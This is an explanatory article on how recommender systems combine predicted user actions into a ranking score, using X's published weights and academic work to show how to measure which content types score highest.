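# Finding out which content a recommender's reward model scores highest

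## What is the reward in a recommender, and what makes a content pattern score high?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, songs or products to show a person, and in what order. A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, so the recommender gives each plausible item a numerical *score* and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. Most of the score comes from statistical models trained on records of past behaviour, such as who clicked on what, who watched to the end and who replied. Engineers don't write a rule into these models that angry posts or appeals for comments should score high, so someone has to study the scores to find out whether they do.

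The score is also a stand-in. A platform may want people to be glad of what they saw, but it cannot observe this while ranking, so it ranks by something it can measure. What the platform wants is the *target*, and the measurable quantity used instead is the *proxy objective*. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the example that if shops sold apples on looks alone, the apples on offer would look good and taste bland. Taste is the target and appearance is the proxy. Appearance is a reasonable proxy in that a rotten apple usually looks rotten, but it misses differences in taste that aren't visible, and growers who breed for looks will make it a worse guide to taste. Cunningham therefore expects clicks and replies to work tolerably well for jokes and pictures, which people can judge immediately, and badly for factual claims, whose truth readers cannot see when they click.

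*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) lists reasons why no real recommender's estimate of a user's affinity for an item equals the item's worth to that user. Among the reasons are that the estimates are uncertain and that people get value from long use of a service rather than from any single item. The paper starts, as theoretical work sometimes does, from an idealised recommender in which the two are equal, so showing the highest-scored item is best by definition.

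### From opening the app to seeing a feed

When someone opens a social app, the system first narrows its whole stock of items to a *candidate pool* for that person. It uses quick, rough methods because a careful model could not get through the whole stock in time. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* notes that several candidate generators may work side by side, each nominating its own subset. X's feed, for instance, draws on posts from inside and outside the user's network, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). In *Better Feeds*, an expert report on feed design, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) include a moderation step before the candidate pool is formed, in which the platform removes items that break its rules.

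A slower and more accurate *ranking model* then makes several predictions for each item in the pool, each from its own *prediction head*. Its inputs describe the user, the item and the situation (time of day, device, recent activity). One head estimates the probability that the user will like a post, another that they will reply to it, and another that they will report it to the moderators. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual design as one shared network with a separate output layer for each behaviour.

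The system next has to turn these predictions into one number. In the commonest design it multiplies each prediction by a *weight* and adds up the results:

s(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(u,i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and k runs over the behaviours that the model predicts. pₖ(u,i) is the prediction for behaviour k, usually a probability but sometimes a quantity such as expected viewing time. The platform sets the weight wₖ, which is negative for behaviours it wants to avoid, such as reports and blocks. The sum s(u,i) is the score. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) give the formula in this form for the home feed of the image-sharing site Pinterest in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. They point out that engineers can change the weights without retraining the ranking model.

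An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic for one user and two posts.

| Post | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Report (weight −50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.55 |

The angry post scores higher, even though this user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the reply weight were cut from 10 to 2, the photo would score 0.22 and the angry post 0.07.

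After scoring, the system reorders the list for other reasons, such as keeping one author or format from filling the screen. This step is called *re-ranking*. Cunningham describes hundreds of further tweaks that raise or lower items based on media type, whether the user follows the author, or the output of a spam classifier. Some adjustments come before scoring. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* places its measures against problematic content at the narrowing-down stage, before the predictions.

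Real systems also depart from the plain sum. *UniRec* (2026) deals with systems that combine predictions into a score twice, once in a coarse pre-ranking and again in the final ranking. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula that multiplies the predictions instead of adding them. Each weight in such a product is usually an exponent, so taking the logarithm gives a weighted sum of the predictions' logarithms. One near-zero prediction makes the whole product small, whereas in a sum a high prediction elsewhere can make up for it.

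### Three objects called a reward

The word *reward* comes from reinforcement learning, a training method where a system tries actions, gets a number for each, and shifts towards those with higher numbers. In writing on recommenders, the word now refers to three different things.

One is the weighted score above, which need not be used in training. It sorts existing items and directly affects only the order of the feed.

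The reward can also include a model trained on ratings or survey answers to predict satisfaction more directly than clicks do. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5, reduces the answers to two classes, and trains a small model to predict the class. The prediction becomes one more input to the weighted score. The small model's inputs include the main model's predictions of user behaviour, so it can correct the main model's biases but could also reproduce some of them.

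Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, ask viewers on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou whether they are satisfied with the current video. They use the answers to train the ranking model itself, through a separate set of parameters so that the far more plentiful clicks and viewing times do not outweigh them. They call clicks and watch time indirect proxies of satisfaction. A survey answer is closer to the target but is still a proxy, because it records a judgment made partway through one video, and only from people who chose to answer. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) likewise treats questionnaire answers as a good approximation of satisfaction, which platforms typically cannot observe.

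The remaining reward is the number that developers use to train a *generative recommender*, a model that produces the identifier of the next item directly instead of sorting a pool. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), also from Kuaishou, describes a recommender that generates a batch of videos for a user and a separate network that gives each video a preference score. The training procedure subtracts the batch average from each score, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and then makes videos with a positive result more likely and videos with a negative result less likely. The OneRec team introduced the preference score to replace hand-set weights on separate predictions. But the team still sets a weight for each behaviour in the scoring network's loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), where the weights' effect can't be worked out by simple multiplication.

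Developers have tried other numbers as the reward. *GenRec* (2026) also uses a learned preference score. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) compares three kinds of reward: rules that check the generated item against the correct one, a measure of similarity in meaning, and another recommender's score. If the recommender is a language-model assistant, the reward may also cover its reply. *RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for training models to judge whether an assistant followed instructions, kept to the facts, answered the query and predicted the user's behaviour.

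The three objects overlap in practice. *ReAlign* (2026) builds the reward model for a generative system from prediction heads and a weighted sum, so its training reward uses the feed ranker's formula. From here on, *reward model* means any learned function, including a ranking model, whose output either orders a recommender's items or is what the recommender is trained to maximise.

### How a content pattern gets into the score

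The angry post's score of 0.55 may come from the behaviour the platform chose to predict, the weight on that behaviour, or what the model learned about which posts prompt it.

Someone has to choose which behaviours to reward before setting any numbers. Counting a reply as a good sign is one such choice, though a reply can be thanks or an insult. Moehring and colleagues class comments as ambiguous signals because people comment both on items they like and on items they dislike. Once replies count, content can rank high by provoking them, whether they are friendly or not.

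How much this matters depends on the weight. With a reply weight of 2, the angry post scores lower than the photo for the same user and the same predictions. A weight raises the score of all content that draws the behaviour, including kinds nobody had in mind when they set it.

The 0.06 is itself an estimate, based on replies to similar posts in the training data. It may be correct, it may be an error from thin data, or it may reflect the author's followers rather than the post's anger. Cunningham reports that the best predictors are often simple: how often this user engaged with similar items, and how often other users engaged with this one. A post can therefore get a high reply prediction because other people have already replied to it. In that case, its tone affects the score only through people's reactions to that tone.

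Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, put these sources into one equation. For a given item, they write the prediction for behaviour j as

yⱼ = v + bⱼ + ξⱼ + eⱼ

where v is what the item is worth to the user on reflection, bⱼ is the user's leaning towards behaviour j apart from that worth, ξⱼ is estimation error, and eⱼ is the effort that the item's producer put into provoking the behaviour, for instance with a clickbait title. The weights come in afterwards, when the system combines the predictions. The term b goes with the choice of behaviour. Milli and colleagues hold that a like is better evidence of value than a click, because people may click on good and bad items alike but tend to keep their likes for good ones. The term e covers patterns that come from outside the model: once creators know that replies count, they write for replies.

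The equation is an idealisation, because it adds its terms together and no platform can measure v. But it shows that b and e would still enter the score even if the model had no estimation error.

### Highest for whom, and out of what?

Since a score belongs to a pair of user and item, the question of which content scores highest has no single answer until someone fixes the users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, split the score r(u,i) in a way that helps here:

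r(u,i) = m(i) + ε(u,i)

The *item mean* m(i) is the item's average score over a fixed set of users' histories, and the *residual* ε(u,i) is user u's score for the item minus that mean. Suppose a cookery video scores 0.5 for everyone, while a chess video scores 0.9 for one user in ten and 0.1 for the rest. The chess video's item mean is only 0.18, but it still ranks above the cookery video for that tenth of users. An analyst who looks only at averages will miss patterns that score high for a small group. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the probability that a given user is satisfied with an item and the item's overall satisfaction rate.

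The candidate pool affects what reaches the top of the list as much as the users do. If half the posts in the pool are angry, a top ten that is half angry doesn't show that the score favours anger. The score may also have filtered the pool already. *SilverTorch* (2025) describes a system that combines its predictions into a score at the retrieval stage, so items the score disfavours may never reach the pool. Comparing the top of the list with such a pool will tend to understate the score's overall effect.

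Adjustments can mislead in another way, which Cunningham describes in a footnote. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated across all available content, and the platform lowers the scores of low-quality items. A low-quality item then reaches users only if it is unusually engaging. Among the items people see, engaging content will look lower in quality than average, even though the prediction model does not favor low-quality items.

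A *content attribute* is any describable property of an item, such as anger, length or topic. Here, an attribute "scores high" for a stated set of users if it is more common among the items with the highest scores before re-ranking than in the candidate pool they came from. This is separate from *exposure*, which is how often users see items with that attribute.

### Whether the model takes in the content at all

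An *identifier-based* ranking model receives only an ID for each item, with none of its content. Training assigns each ID a list of numbers and adjusts them according to who interacted with the item and what else those people chose. A *content-reading* model takes the item's text, images or sound as input. *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* (2023) says that identifier-based models had led the research field for over a decade, and found that models built on text and image encoders had come to perform comparably, though training them took a lot of computation.

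An identifier with few interactions has a poorly trained list of numbers, as *Multi-Modality is All You Need for Transferable Recommender Systems* (2023) explains, whereas a new item's text is available from the start. *An Empirical Study of Training ID-Agnostic Multi-modal Sequential Recommenders* (2024) reports a test on new items from one dataset, in which the identifier-based model placed the right item in its top ten in under 0.1 per cent of cases. A model working from text did so in about 2.9 per cent of cases, which is also low but more than thirty times as high.

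Which methods can work depends on whether the model takes content or only identifiers as input. If it takes content, an analyst can rewrite a post in a calmer tone and see whether its score changes. The same edit has no effect on an identifier-based model's score, because the text isn't an input. Angry posts may still score high in an identifier-based model if the same people keep replying to them, but to detect this the analyst has to label the posts separately and compare the highest-scoring ones with the whole pool.

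Many systems fall in between. OneRec represents each video with three codes, from coarse to fine. It derives them from the video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and sample frames, and from data on which videos the same people watch. An edit to a caption changes the codes only if it moves the video across a boundary between them. The reward model and the recommender may also use different inputs. In one of the set-ups that Li, Li and colleagues tested, the recommender generates content-based codes, while the model that supplies its reward uses only interaction histories. Rewriting a product description could change the product's codes in that recommender, but it would not change the reward.

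## What do the published weights tell you, and what do they hide?

Engineers choose the weights by hand, which makes them the easiest part of a score to inspect. Once a platform publishes them, anyone can see how much a predicted reply adds to a post's score, without labelling or editing any posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the significant predictions behind that feed, such as how long a person will look at a post, and the signals that go into each one. X, formerly Twitter, has published code and, at times, the weights themselves. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) calls X the only major social network to have opened any part of its recommendation algorithm. X is therefore the best available test of how much an analyst can learn from the weights alone.

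### X's releases from 2023 to August 2026

Twitter first published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The most informative numbers were in a README, the text file that explains a code repository. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them there. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports his reading that a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75 retweets.

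The file changed soon afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes one update since the release and warns that platforms often adjust their weights. That update probably explains why *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a like at 0.5 and a reply at 13.5. At those weights a reply counts as much as 27 likes, half the number Allen had read. Engadget was still repeating the earlier figure of 27 retweets in 2026.

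Even with the right weights, outsiders could not compute a score because the release lacked key settings, the list of inputs, the trained model and the data, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. According to the documentation quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) built on X's own language model, Grok, now determines what is relevant from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. This time X left out the weights "for security reasons", and the researchers Engadget interviewed criticized the release. John Thickstun of Cornell called it "redacted" and said that nobody could really audit the system with it. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon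 wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of its design. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social platforms, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the old system scored posts by their actual likes and shares, while the new one uses predictions. That doesn't match the 2023 README. In Allen's reading, each term in its formula was already the predicted probability that a given user would act. The distinction affects the arithmetic below.

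A release on 15 May 2026 supplied some of what Lazzaroni had found missing. xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026) describes a pre-trained model and a single script that uses it to run retrieval and then ranking. The newsletter writer behind Machine Learning At Scale had assumed that the hand-tuned weighted sum was gone, but found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions. X's engineers were therefore still deciding how much each of the model's outputs should count, although they had stopped engineering its inputs by hand.

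The working weights followed on 13 August 2026, along with the code that trains and serves Phoenix, X's ranking model, and the code that filters posts. *Auf GitHub* (Pensler) reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, described the package as the central ranking code that fetches posts and arranges them for a particular user. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that it wanted to let people find out for themselves whether the platform limits their reach and why they see particular content. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the main weights.

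| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

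Other readers of the code arrived at the same figures. Social Media Today, citing the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, puts a copied link at about 20 and replies, quotes and direct messages at about 5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walkthrough of the repository, has the same ratios. It also reports that the model predicts whether a user will linger on a post at all, but that this prediction has a weight of 0 and so doesn't affect the sum, while each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004.

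Each row of the table is an action a user might take, and none refers to anger, topic or truthfulness. How much these attributes raise the weighted sum depends on the model's predictions, which the table does not include.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will like or report the post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. Existing likes affect a post's score only if they change what the model predicts for the next viewer. When the weights came out, people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and spread the claim that a single report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them.

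According to X's comment, as Antipov relays it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If an average post has a 5 per cent chance of a like from a given viewer, its chance of a report is at most 0.005 per cent. The like term then adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report term subtracts at most 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117. The report term is therefore less than half the size of the like term on an average post, even though its weight is 468 times as large.

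*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found an explanation in the code that X's engineers set the weights to allow for how common each action is, since a rare action with a small weight would never affect anything. This makes the weights hard to read as a measure of what X values. The weight of 20 for a copied link may mean that X values copied links highly, or only that few people copy them, and the number alone doesn't show which. Reports that translate the weights into points per action, as Social Media Today's does, lose this distinction.

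The same misreading produced a fear that groups could lower a post's ranking by reporting it together. Antipov reports that, according to X's code comments, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. People who open a post from a link in a group chat and report it should therefore have little effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, noting that the formula has no fixed penalty per report but that coordinated reports could still reach the training data or the moderation system, which are outside the formula.

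Averages still don't settle which posts come out on top. Ranking depends on differences between posts, and for two posts a and b shown to the same user the difference in score is

s(u,a) − s(u,b) = Σₖ wₖ [pₖ(u,a) − pₖ(u,b)]

A term affects the order of posts only to the extent that its predictions vary between them. If every post in the candidate pool had the same probability of a report, the report term would lower all their scores by the same amount and leave their order unchanged, whether its weight was −234 or −2,340. A rough measure of a term's influence over a pool is |wₖ|σₖ, the size of its weight times the standard deviation of its predictions (how far they typically lie from their average).

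In an invented example, like probabilities in a pool have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the like term has an influence of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The probabilities of a copied link have a standard deviation of 0.0002, so that term has an influence of 20 × 0.0002 = 0.004. Likes would then affect the order of this feed five times as much as copied links, although their weight is one-fortieth as large.

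The measure is rough because predictions tend to move together. If the posts that draw replies also draw reports, the two terms partly cancel, and neither has the effect that its own spread suggests. The covariances between predictions therefore matter as well as the spreads, and X has published neither. Computing them requires the live model's parameters and a realistic sample of users and posts. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the live parameters among the things X held back, along with X's method for assembling each user's history of actions.

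### A joke and a quarrel

Two invented posts show the effect the August weights can have. One is a joke that many people would like and few would reply to. The other is a quarrel that fewer people would like, more would reply to, and somewhat more would reject. The table gives the probability that one viewer takes each action and, after the equals sign, what that probability contributes to the score.

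| Predicted action | Weight | Joke | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.08 = +0.0400 | 0.03 = +0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.004 = +0.0200 | 0.03 = +0.1500 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 = −0.0216 | 0.002 = −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 = −0.0023 | 0.0001 = −0.0234 |
| **Score** | | **0.036** | **0.055** |

The quarrel scores higher only because it draws more replies. The joke does better on every other row. The viewer is more likely to like it, a quarter as likely to tap "not interested" and a tenth as likely to report it. Together these advantages are worth 0.111, less than the 0.130 the quarrel gains from its extra replies.

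Reports matter about as much as likes here. The gap of five percentage points in like probability changes the score by 0.025, while the gap of less than 0.01 percentage points in report probability changes it by 0.021.

The result is also fragile. The joke would come first if the reply weight were below about 4.3. If the quarrel's report probability were 0.0004 instead of 0.0001, its score would fall to about −0.015. X's code squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so the quarrel would rank below every post with an ordinary positive score. That is a difference of only 0.0003 in the predicted probability of an action so rare that the model has few examples to learn from.

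The example leaves out viewing time, which could also reverse the result. Its weight of 0.004 per second is tiny beside 20 or −234, but it multiplies a number of seconds that can run into the tens, while those weights multiply probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If the model predicted that the viewer would spend five seconds longer on the joke than on the quarrel, the joke would gain 0.02, slightly more than the quarrel's winning margin. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the model may rescale its time predictions before they are added to the sum, in which case the effect could be larger or smaller.

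The reply weight of 5 doesn't apply to every pair of users. The same walk through the code describes a bonus of 15 on the reply term for original posts between people who follow each other. If the viewer and both authors are mutual followers, the joke scores 0.096 and the quarrel 0.505. The bonus multiplies only predicted replies, so among posts from mutual followers it favours the ones the viewer is most likely to answer, according to the model's predictions.

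X then adjusts the sum before it builds the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. A stranger's quarrel would drop to 0.041 and still score higher than a joke from an account the viewer follows. An author's second post in the same list keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, so a quarrel that was a followed account's second post would score 0.0345, just below the joke. X can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and this placement depends much less on the weighted sum.

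These results come from the weights and eight made-up probabilities, and they depend mostly on the probabilities. Whether quarrels really outrank jokes on X depends on what Phoenix has learned from X's users.

### Changes after August

On 20 October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to its recommendations. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes them as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. Details of the releases since August come mainly from one user, who reads each release with the help of an AI model and posts the differences. That user's thread on the December release, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, is weaker evidence than the August figures, which several readers of the code reported independently.

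According to the thread, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.27 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The weight on likes rose to 0.708, while those on reports, mutes and blocks did not change. If an ordinary reply still has a weight of 5, these changes reverse the order of the two example posts, with the joke now scoring about 0.046 and the quarrel about 0.036. Nearly two-thirds of the change in the gap between them comes from "not interested" and the rest from likes. The posts and the predictions are the same as before, so an analyst who used the August table in December would have ranked the wrong post higher.

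The thread also describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. In July, X was already using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from the programme that shares advertising revenue with creators, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). The new labels would affect the ranking. X added them to the code on 19 November, switched off. In the December release, the system looks up the labels of the 200 leading candidates each time it builds a feed, and a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. The thread's author could not find the last switch in the public code and is guessing that X has turned it on.

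If the quarrel got this label under the August weights, it would lose the whole 0.15 from replies and its score would fall to about −0.095. But it might well not get the label, which is for posts that solicit replies, such as one that ends by asking readers whether they agree. An angry post can draw a hundred replies without asking for any. How Grok decides which posts to label depends on its instructions, which the August release did not include, according to *What's missing*.

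These rules change the form of the score as well as its size. The plain formula has one weight per behaviour. With the bonus for mutual followers and the labels for bait, the weight itself depends on the user and the post:

s(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ(u,i) pₖ(u,i)

For a reply, wₖ(u,i) is 20 between mutual followers on an original post, 0 on a post with the reply-bait label if the switch is on, and 5 otherwise. Through the label, a post's wording can also affect its score without going through a prediction of what the viewer will do.

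Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has said that the algorithm once favoured replies but that "this is no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. The published weights partly support him. In 2023 a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, or 54 times in Allen's reading, and by August 2026 it had ten times. But the 2023 and 2026 weights multiply the outputs of different models, and a reply weight of 5 was still enough to rank the quarrel first. The smaller weight shows that X turned the reply term down, but it doesn't show that posts which provoke replies have stopped ranking highest.

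### Which behaviours deserve a large weight?

X published its list of weights without explaining why a reply should count ten times as much as a like, beyond the remark about rarity. Milli and colleagues built the equation in the previous section, with its terms for value, leaning, error and effort, to work out what the weights should be. They judge each behaviour by three properties.

*Value-faithfulness* is how much more likely a user is to perform the behaviour on an item they value than on one they value less. *Noisiness* is the variance of the model's estimation error, which tends to be higher where there is little training data. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard it is for producers to provoke the behaviour without making better content.

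Their model has one user and two producers, one of whom has made the more valuable item. The system ranks the two items by the weighted sum, and the user is better off if the valuable one comes first. Write VFⱼ for the value-faithfulness of behaviour j, measured as the expected gap between the two items' predictions, and σⱼ² for the variance of its error. If neither producer tries to game the system, the probability of the right order is

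Φ( Σⱼ wⱼVFⱼ / √(2 Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. The numerator is the signal that the weights collect and the denominator is the noise they let in. The ratio is largest when each weight is proportional to VFⱼ/σⱼ².

So the most faithful behaviour shouldn't always get the largest weight. Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.01, and replies have 0.3 and 0.06. The ratios of faithfulness to error variance are 20 and 5. Likes should then get four times the weight of replies, even though replies are more faithful, because the model predicts likes much more precisely.

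The formula also gives some support to X's reasoning about reports. If two behaviours differ only in that one is a thousand times rarer, with gaps and errors a thousand times smaller, then the rarer one's value-faithfulness is a thousand times lower and its variance a million times lower, so its best weight is a thousand times higher. A sensible designer would therefore put a big weight on a rare action, provided the errors shrink in proportion to the probabilities. For very rare actions they may not, since the model has few cases to learn from.

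When creators respond to the weights, each divides their effort among the behaviours in proportion to wⱼ/Aⱼ, where Aⱼ measures how hard behaviour j is to provoke. Creators will therefore probably write for behaviours that have large weights and are easy to provoke. Copying a post's link has the largest positive weight in the August table, and the thread on X's December release mentions a check for "copy link bait", meaning posts that ask readers to copy the link. Replies are also easy to provoke, and a label that cancels them is one way to stop creators from benefiting from that effort.

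In the model, both producers have the same costs and put in the same effort, so their efforts cancel and the better item wins as often as before. Strategy-robustness has no effect on the user. The producers are worse off because they spent effort and gained nothing. This result depends on the assumption that an item's value stays fixed while its producer works on provoking people, and Facebook's history suggests that this is too optimistic.

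When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each five times the weight of an ordinary like. Milli and colleagues cite internal evidence that the weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Facebook changed its weights again in 2018, when it adopted a measure called "meaningful social interactions". Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned the company that the change was helping divisive posts spread and so encouraging people to make them. Leaked company documents describe research in the European Union in which political parties felt that the new algorithm had forced them to be more negative on Facebook, and that this pushed them towards more extreme policy positions. In the terms of the model, the parties spent effort to keep up with one another, but that effort also changed what they published and users read, and perhaps what the parties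 stood for. Allen thought Twitter's 2023 formula, with its emphasis on replies, was "very similar" to Facebook's.

Milli and colleagues also tried their method on data about roughly 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. The weights that were best for users in their sense delivered more user value than weights that ignored the variance of the predictions. They also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the sites people would see, though the method hadn't aimed at either. This is encouraging for anyone who sets weights, but it doesn't help much with judging X's, because the code doesn't include a measurement of how faithfully a reply on X reflects what the user values. Getting one would require asking users what they valued and comparing their answers with their behavior.

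### Tracing the code back from the feed

In November, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, published the most systematic audit of what X's code shows and what it leaves out. Audits of source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 studies of algorithms in which only one inspected source code directly, and that study looked at news apps.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read straight through, so Bekavac and Mayer start at the assembled timeline and trace each decision back to the components and data that produced it, which they call a backwards walk. Each trail either ends inside the repository or leaves it. A *dead end* is a point where running code depends on something that X has not released. They sort the components into four classes.

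| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to 0–100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The step that attaches Grok's annotations to a post |
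| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts |

At each step they also check that the component is connected to the feed that X serves. This mattered because X had left old code in place. Files that no current pipeline uses refer to 36 settings that the release doesn't define, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking model. Someone searching the repository for weights could easily have found these and drawn conclusions about a system that no longer runs.

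Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends on the live path, including the ranking models, Grok's instructions and label definitions, the lists from which X picks evergreen posts, and the values of 30 ranking weights. The code gives each weight a default of 0.0 and most a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000. The defaults would give every post a base score of zero, so the real values must come from a configuration outside the code. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the release shows which kinds of engagement the system predicts, but not which of them it rewards.

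That conclusion applies to the code Bekavac and Mayer read, which was the older Twitter repository as updated in September 2025. They did not analyse the new repository that X opened in January 2026, because their work had already begun and X's help pages still referred to the old one. The August release went into the new repository and resolves the question about rewards that the old one left open. Under their classification, publishing the values of the weights moves such a component from class II to class I. The 2025 code contained only calls to Phoenix, which was then an alternative model that was switched off. Phoenix's design and training code are now public, but its live parameters are not.

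Other findings carry over better. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from authors with a blue checkmark, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code instead passes the checkmark to the ranking model as an input, and how much it helps or hurts depends on parameters that outsiders don't have. A full table of weights would not reveal this effect, because the checkmark changes the model's predictions before the weights are applied. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the checkmark turned on and off, a kind of test covered in the section after next. The effect of any other property that a model takes in, including a post's tone, can be hidden in the same way.

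The published weights also help distinguish features that affect the feed from those that only exist in the code. For example, Grok can label a post's political inclination, but nothing in the 2025 code uses that label for ranking. It is unclear whether the reply-bait labels of late 2026 affect ranking, because the switch that would show this is missing. Antipov notes that some of the August settings vary between experimental groups, so two users may have different score functions on the same day. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

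Publishing Grok's instructions would only partly help. A language model may label the same post differently on a second run, so an auditor with the instructions could still get a different label from the one X used. In the 2025 code, X labels each post once and stores the result. To work out why a particular post lost its place, an auditor would also need the stored labels.

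## Which items and content types come out on top?

Whether a recommender ranks quarrels above jokes depends mostly on its ranking model's predictions. Anyone who can run the model can find out by scoring many posts and looking at the highest scorers. Platform staff can use the live model, while outsiders have to use a released version or build a substitute.

### Counting what rises

The analyst first chooses a sample of users and a pool of posts for each. Bekavac and Mayer estimate that the pool behind an X timeline contains about 1,700 posts, so a sample of 1,000 users gives about 1.7 million pairs of user and post. The model scores every pair, and the analyst keeps the highest-scoring 1 per cent of each user's posts, which is 17 posts.

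Next, the posts need labels for the attributes being studied. People are best at judging subtle attributes such as sarcasm, but they are slow. A sensible approach is to have them label a few hundred posts, then use those labels to check a classifier or language model that labels the rest. Some attributes need a proxy. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) wanted to study false claims on X, but nobody has yet fact-checked a new post when the system ranks it, so they labelled posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to. This method leaves out false posts without links.

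The analyst can now compare the top slice with the pool. The *lift* of attribute a is

lift(a) = (share of top-slice posts with a) / (share of pool posts with a)

If 8 per cent of posts in the pool are angry and 24 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent are angry, the lift is 24/8 = 3. An angry post has a 3 per cent chance of reaching the top 1 per cent, against 1 per cent for the average post. For a post that isn't angry, the chance is 1% × 76/92, or about 0.83 per cent, so angry posts are about 3.6 times as likely to reach the top as posts that aren't.

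A lift cannot exceed one divided by the attribute's share of the pool. The limit is 12.5 for anger in this example and 2 for an attribute that half the pool has. A lift of 2 could therefore mean that every post at the top has the attribute, or that a rare kind of post makes up 0.1 per cent of the pool and 0.2 per cent of the top. Giving both shares next to the lift shows which is the case.

Lifts from successive stages multiply. If 4 per cent of all posts on the platform are angry, and retrieval doubles that share to 8 per cent of the pool and ranking triples it to 24 per cent of the top posts, the total lift is 6. Comparing the top posts with the pool alone would miss the doubling at retrieval. The analyst can also re-sort the same posts by a single term of the score, such as the weighted reply prediction, to see whether that term produces the lift. Re-sorting them after applying X's discount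 on strangers' posts would show how much the discount raises or lowers the lift.

Labelling errors usually pull lifts towards 1. For example, if 8 per cent of the pool and 24 per cent of the top slice are angry posts, the true lift is 3. A classifier that catches 80 per cent of angry posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will label 11 per cent of the pool and 23 per cent of the top slice as angry, so the measured lift will be 2.1. If the classifier makes more mistakes on the kind of post that scores high, the errors can move the lift towards 1 or away from it.

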